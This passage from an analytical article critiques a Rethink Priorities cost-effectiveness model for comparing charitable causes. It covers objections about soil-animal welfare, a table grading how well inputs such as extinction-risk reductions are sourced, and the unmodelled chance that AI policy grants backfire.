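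Vasco Grilo, who had earlier corrected Bostrom's multiplication, objected that the model leaves out soil animals. Cage-free farming changes how much feed hens need and therefore how much land farmers use. Grilo estimates that the change in land use affects the welfare of ants and termites far more than cage-free farming helps the hens, though he doesn't know whether the effect is good or bad. He asked why the model leaves out these effects but includes effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain.

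Rethink Priorities replied that researchers already have frameworks for modelling extinction risk, and that people at least agree the end of civilisation would be bad. But that agreement doesn't cover whether a grant makes extinction less likely, which the model has to estimate. The AI fund's scores show how doubtful that can be. Another commenter thought the model should leave out both soil animals and the distant future, because people know so little about either.

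### Which inputs remain unsourced

Graded in the same way as Hazem's inputs, the fund's numbers range from partly measured to guessed.

| Input | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hens helped per dollar | Campaign records and an evaluator's estimate, adjusted by guesses | Model output |
| Cut for advanced AI, 40% at launch | Informal conversations and Davis's judgement | One person's guess |
| Shares of extinction risk | Best guesses after consulting experts | Unsourced, without a record of the answers |
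| Reduction in risk per grant | Best guesses after consulting experts | Unsourced, without a record of the answers |
| Cut-off at the best 2.5% | The modellers' judgement | A choice, which no data could settle |
| Credences in worldviews and aggregation methods | The modellers' judgement, informed by research | Mostly choices |

The methodology page doesn't name the experts behind the estimates of extinction risk or give the questions they were asked and their answers. If Rethink Priorities published this information, readers could see how those two inputs were elicited, though the inputs would still be guesses.

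For the AI fund, the most important missing number is the chance that a grant does harm. The model's treatment of diminishing returns doesn't supply it, because it doesn't distinguish projects that become less likely to work as funding grows from projects that become more likely to backfire. Rethink Priorities notes that one bad intervention can damage others in the same policy area, and that this may matter most for AI. It could ask a panel how often AI policy grants backfire and how much damage they do, then publish the answers with the chance of harm at which the AI fund's score reaches zero.
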